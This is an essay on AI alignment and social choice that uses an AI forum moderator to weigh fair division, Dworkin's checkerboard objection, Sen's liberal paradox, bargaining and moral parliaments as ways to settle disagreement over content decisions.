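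*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 2,508 participants, of how people choose such principles for AI. People who did not know their own position chose principles that prioritise the worst-off more often than people who did, and were more likely to endorse them on reflection. The researchers attribute this to greater concern for fairness rather than to politics or attitudes to risk.

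The studies show that hiding people's positions reduces self-interest, but self-interest is only part of the problem here. Ruth would still think removal was censorship if she didn't know which group she belonged to. Rawls's veil also hides moral beliefs, which no experiment can make people forget.

### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aggregating preferences at all, partly because the data may not measure what a developer wants to know. Most users might tell a developer that they would enjoy a model that can write out copyrighted stories, but still think, all things considered, that the model should not do it. Judgements of harm raise a similar problem. If most annotators fail to recognise an antisemitic trope, counting every annotator equally will train the model to miss it too.

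For these cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto and giving extra weight to the people a harmful answer would affect most. Both still allocate decision power, but to people with a particular claim. This part of their argument therefore counts against equal weighting more than against allocating influence in general.

Their other objections concern scale. Maximising everyone's preferences with a single system would be computationally intractable. Such a system would also concentrate great power, and no developer with a realistic chance of building it would have an incentive to make it impartial.

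They propose instead that each AI system follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people with a stake in it. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should serve its user without harming others. On the forum, the three groups would discuss what makes a good moderator. They might agree that it should remove threats, apply the same rules to every author and give reasons, even if they disagree about why those things matter.

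Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the worry that people may fail to agree is less acute than it seems. Each party can have its own system if it has little effect on outsiders, and when the effects are large, the parties have reason to agree on at least minimum safety standards. A system could also follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that impartial deliberation could identify such principles and also guide an AI system's own moral reasoning.

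Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect norms to be much easier to agree on than a single scale for ranking all outcomes. This is plausible, partly because norms can be vague. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents on AI ethics and found that they converged on principles such as transparency and fairness but differed widely on what those principles meant and how to apply them. Similarly, all three groups on the forum could agree that the moderator should remove harmful posts and still disagree about all ten cases.

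### Like cases and opposite principles

The best-known argument against dividing moral questions is in *Law's Empire* (1986), by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He asks why Parliament, given that the British disagree about abortion, shouldn't make it a crime for women born in even-numbered years and allow it for women born in odd ones. He also asks why, if the people of Alabama disagree about racial discrimination, the law shouldn't forbid it on buses and permit it in restaurants. Most people find these "checkerboard laws", as he calls them, unacceptable even though they give each side a share.

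Dworkin thinks the reason is hard to identify. If fairness means giving everyone's opinion its proper influence, it seems to favour such laws. Justice doesn't clearly rule them out in advance either. Someone who thinks abortion bans are unjust has a reason to prefer a ban that applies to half of women to one that applies to all of them. If we can save only some prisoners from torture, we should save those we can, even if luck decides which.

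Dworkin therefore appeals to a separate ideal, integrity, which requires a state to act on one coherent set of principles. A state that prosecutes only women born in even years for having abortions must endorse a principle to justify those prosecutions and reject the same principle to justify leaving other women alone. Integrity can still allow some exceptions. The wiki article *Checkerboard rule* contrasts Dworkin's example with a ban that exempts pregnancies resulting from rape. How a pregnancy began has some logical connection to abortion, whereas the woman's year of birth has none.

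The objection applies to the moderator. Suppose ten members post the same insult. Under a 6/3/1 split, the moderator removes six of the posts, labels three and leaves one alone. An author whose post was removed asks why. If the moderator says such insults do too much harm, it should have removed the other four as well. If it says the largest group was due a turn, that is true but has nothing to do with her post.

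A defender of lotteries could reply, in the spirit of Broome, that the forum treated the ten authors equally because each faced the same chances. That answers a complaint about favouritism, but the forum would still be acting on one principle towards the first author and the opposite principle towards the second. Dworkin's argument succeeds in this case because the moderator has authority over the authors and owes them a reason based on what they wrote.

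The objection has less force when the cases differ. If the moderator follows the 60 on insults to private individuals and the 30 on insults to politicians, it can defend the difference by arguing that politicians should tolerate harsher criticism. Dworkin also accepts arbitrary lines where no principle is at stake, as when a city bans parking on alternate sides of a street on alternate days. Often no principle is at stake in the order in which a forum displays its posts.

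Dworkin also says he would rank a checkerboard law below both consistent alternatives, including the one he thinks wrong. His ranking would undermine the calculation of shares, which assumes that a mixed result is worth something between winning everything and losing everything. If every member of the forum ranked the options as he does, all 100 would prefer a consistent policy of removal to the 6/3/1 split, and the split would be Pareto inefficient. Ruth ranks them differently, since she would rather see seven removals than ten. The number of people who share Dworkin's ranking is an empirical question, and it may differ between insults and abortion.

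### Wishes about other people's screens

Personal filters avoid Dworkin's problem, because each member decides only what she sees. But they can conflict with Pareto efficiency, as Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). In his example, a prude and another man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to the other man, who would enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides for himself, the second man reads it, even though both would prefer that the prude did.

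Now suppose an explicit story appears on the forum. Nora thinks it is degrading, especially to readers who enjoy it. Max thinks everyone should read it, particularly people like Nora. The table gives their utilities.

| Who sees the story | Nora | Max | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Only Nora | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Only Max | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

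Regardless of what the other does, Nora is better off hiding the story on her own screen and Max is better off displaying it on his. So only Max sees it, and each has a utility of 1. Both would have 2 if only Nora saw it. That outcome is best under maximum total utility, leximin and Nash welfare, so a system following any of these rules would show the story to Nora, who wants to hide it, and hide it from Max, who wants to read it.

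Sen concluded that society should not always follow a preference that everyone shares. Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people could instead waive their rights when exercising them would leave them worse off. If Nora and Max agreed to such a bargain, neither would have much reason to complain. But if a moderator calculated the bargain from their utilities, they would not have agreed to it, and the moderator would have to override both filters to carry it out.

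Sen's argument therefore succeeds against a system that counts every wish it can detect. A designer can escape the paradox by counting only Nora's wishes about her own screen and only Max's about his. Showing the story only to Max then satisfies every wish that counts. However, some wishes about other people's screens deserve to count, such as the wish that nobody see one's home address. To distinguish these from Nora's wish to keep Max from reading the story, the designer needs a view about which effects count as harm, and the groups may disagree about that too.

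### A compromise instead of turns

Like a random dictatorship, taking turns can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Suppose two equal groups disagree about whether a forum should remove a kind of post or leave it alone, and each values its own choice at 1 and the other's at 0. Taking turns gives each group an average of 0.5, so both would be better off with a warning label that each values at 0.7. Labelling also treats every author alike, and the forum can defend it with a principle, such as that readers should be warned and left to choose.

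The label is still better for both sides if their sizes are somewhat unequal. With groups of 60 and 40 per cent, taking turns in proportion to size gives them averages of 0.6 and 0.4. But with groups of 80 and 20 per cent, the larger group averages 0.8 from its turns and would lose by always accepting the label.

Nash welfare then finds a mixture. Let the moderator label a fraction z of the posts and decide the rest as the larger group wishes. The groups' utilities are 1 − 0.3z and 0.7z, so the quantity to maximise is

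0.8 ln(1 − 0.3z) + 0.2 ln(0.7z).

Setting the derivative to zero gives z = 2/3. The larger group still averages 0.8, but the smaller one gets 0.47 instead of 0.2. The case against alternation therefore doesn't count against fair division as a whole. But this mixture reopens Dworkin's objection, because people who write similar posts would again receive different treatment.

Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, defends bargaining as a way to choose an AI's aims for a related reason. He argues that voting or averaging moral views can miss attractive compromises.

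Moral disagreements may offer fewer such compromises than disagreements of taste. If one group thinks a post endangers the person it names and the other thinks labels are a form of propaganda, labelling the post does little for either. With two equal groups, a compromise has to be worth more than 0.5 to each to beat taking turns, so if the label is worth only 0.3 to each, both groups do better by alternating.

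### What a share may be used for

Defenders of fair division can reply that they meant it to cover only some options. In their view, an AI system should first discard the options that would wrong someone, and the groups should share decisions only about the rest.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, describe a process that could allow this, although they don't propose fair division. A system first identifies the morally relevant features of each option, then classifies the options as permissible or impermissible, and finally picks a permissible one. Their example is a moderator deciding whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The photograph shows a naked child, who is now a living adult, but it is also an important historical record. If censoring it scores 3 moral points, leaving it up scores 4, and any positive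 score counts as permissible, the moderator may do either. In choosing, it may also consider factors such as efficiency or users' minor preferences.

Rights belong in the earlier stage. A right is a claim an individual holds against everyone else, and it does not weaken when many people want to override it. Gabriel argues that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI, systems must support citizens' rights and meet a standard of public justification. The ten forum members could not use their share to publish somebody's home address in one of every ten cases, and the 60 could not use their larger share to publish it either.

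A moderator that sets some cases aside must decide whether to count them towards any group's share. Suppose safety rules require it to remove the posts in three of the ten cases. If it doesn't count these removals and divides the other seven cases by group size, the groups of 60, 30 and ten get 4.2, 2.1 and 0.7 cases. If it counts the removals as wins for the 60, who wanted them anyway, the 60 get only three more cases, the 30 get three and the ten get one. Not counting them seems better, because the removals protect the people under threat and are not a favour to the largest group, but it leaves each of the smaller groups with 30% less than counting them would.

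The reply works well when the groups agree on what is permissible and disagree about the rest. But it doesn't help with Ruth. She thinks removal is impermissible and that the moderator should have discarded that option before the sharing began, so counting it as permissible already decides the disagreement against her.

### Trading in a moral parliament

Proportional voting can also model a moral parliament, an idea the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed for an individual who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. For an AI system, each view could instead have delegates in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

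Delegates can bargain, giving way on issues their view considers minor in return for influence over those it considers grave. Suppose half the forum's disputes concern threats and half concern satire, and two equal groups disagree about both. One group values winning all the disputes about threats at 9 and all those about satire at 1, while the other has the opposite values. Each group gets 5 if they take turns within each topic, but 9 if each decides the topic it cares about more.

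The trade also treats all posts about the same topic alike. But Dworkin's example of buses and restaurants is also a division by topic, and it is no less arbitrary than a division by year of birth. The forum needs a principle that explains both of its rules, such as that people's safety takes priority and humour should otherwise be free. If the two rules have nothing in common except that each group won one, an author can still complain.

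Some moral views also leave little room for trade. A delegate who believes that an act is always wrong cannot accept it in return for something else. If the parliament gives way to such delegates, any group can gain by declaring its wishes absolute, but if it outvotes them, they end up in the same position as Ruth.

### Choosing the principles

Those who prefer principles to shares face a similar difficulty, since somebody must choose the principles. Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining people's views moves moral questions elsewhere, often where they are harder to see, rather than avoiding them. Someone still decides who takes part, how to measure their judgements and which procedure combines them. Baum and Slavkovik apply this criticism to principles that come from fair deliberation as well as to ordinary RLHF. Gabriel acknowledged in 2020 that voting on principles could bring back the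 paradoxes of social choice. He hoped that people could use public debate to compare the available procedures, none of which is likely to be perfect.

Fair division could be applied at this stage, for instance by letting each group write some of the rules. With ten rules, the 60 would write six, the 30 three and the ten one. But if one rule requires removing personal insults and another forbids removing political speech, they conflict whenever someone insults a politician. Whoever decides which rule takes precedence then has more influence than their share of the rules gives them.

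A weighted lottery over complete sets of rules would at least produce a coherent result. The smallest group, with ten people, would have a 10 per cent chance of writing all the rules. But a single draw is a poor way to give each group its share, because the smallest group would most likely get nothing for as long as the rules lasted, and if it did win, the other 90 people would live under rules they had rejected.

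Sharing influence over the process while requiring a single coherent result is more promising. Dworkin's objection allows for this, because he thinks every view should have a voice in the deliberation. He also thinks people may compromise over which scheme of justice to adopt, provided that the scheme itself does not combine opposed principles. A deliberative council with seats in proportion to the groups' sizes would fit this description.

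Proportional seats do not guarantee proportional influence, however. Suppose the council has 60, 30 and 10 members from the three groups, and each group votes together. Under simple majority rule, the 60 decide everything. If a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, the 60 need one other group and either will do, so the 10 have as strong a bargaining position as the 30. If it needs three-quarters, the 60 and the 30 must both agree, and the 10 never make a difference. A council that wants to protect its smallest group therefore has to consider its voting rule as well as its seats, and may need to give that group a veto over certain questions.

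Even well-chosen principles leave individual decisions open to dispute. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that researchers should focus less on how people take part in training AI and more on how to make AI accountable to the people it affects. They compare AI systems with unelected officials, such as those in public health, who often make controversial decisions. People have good reason to accept these decisions when the officials are under indirect democratic control and can give reasonable justifications that others may contest. On a forum, this could mean elected rule-makers and a panel that hears appeals. If the ten had a seat on that panel, their representative could insist on a reason for each removal, though the seat would not guarantee them any fixed number of cases.
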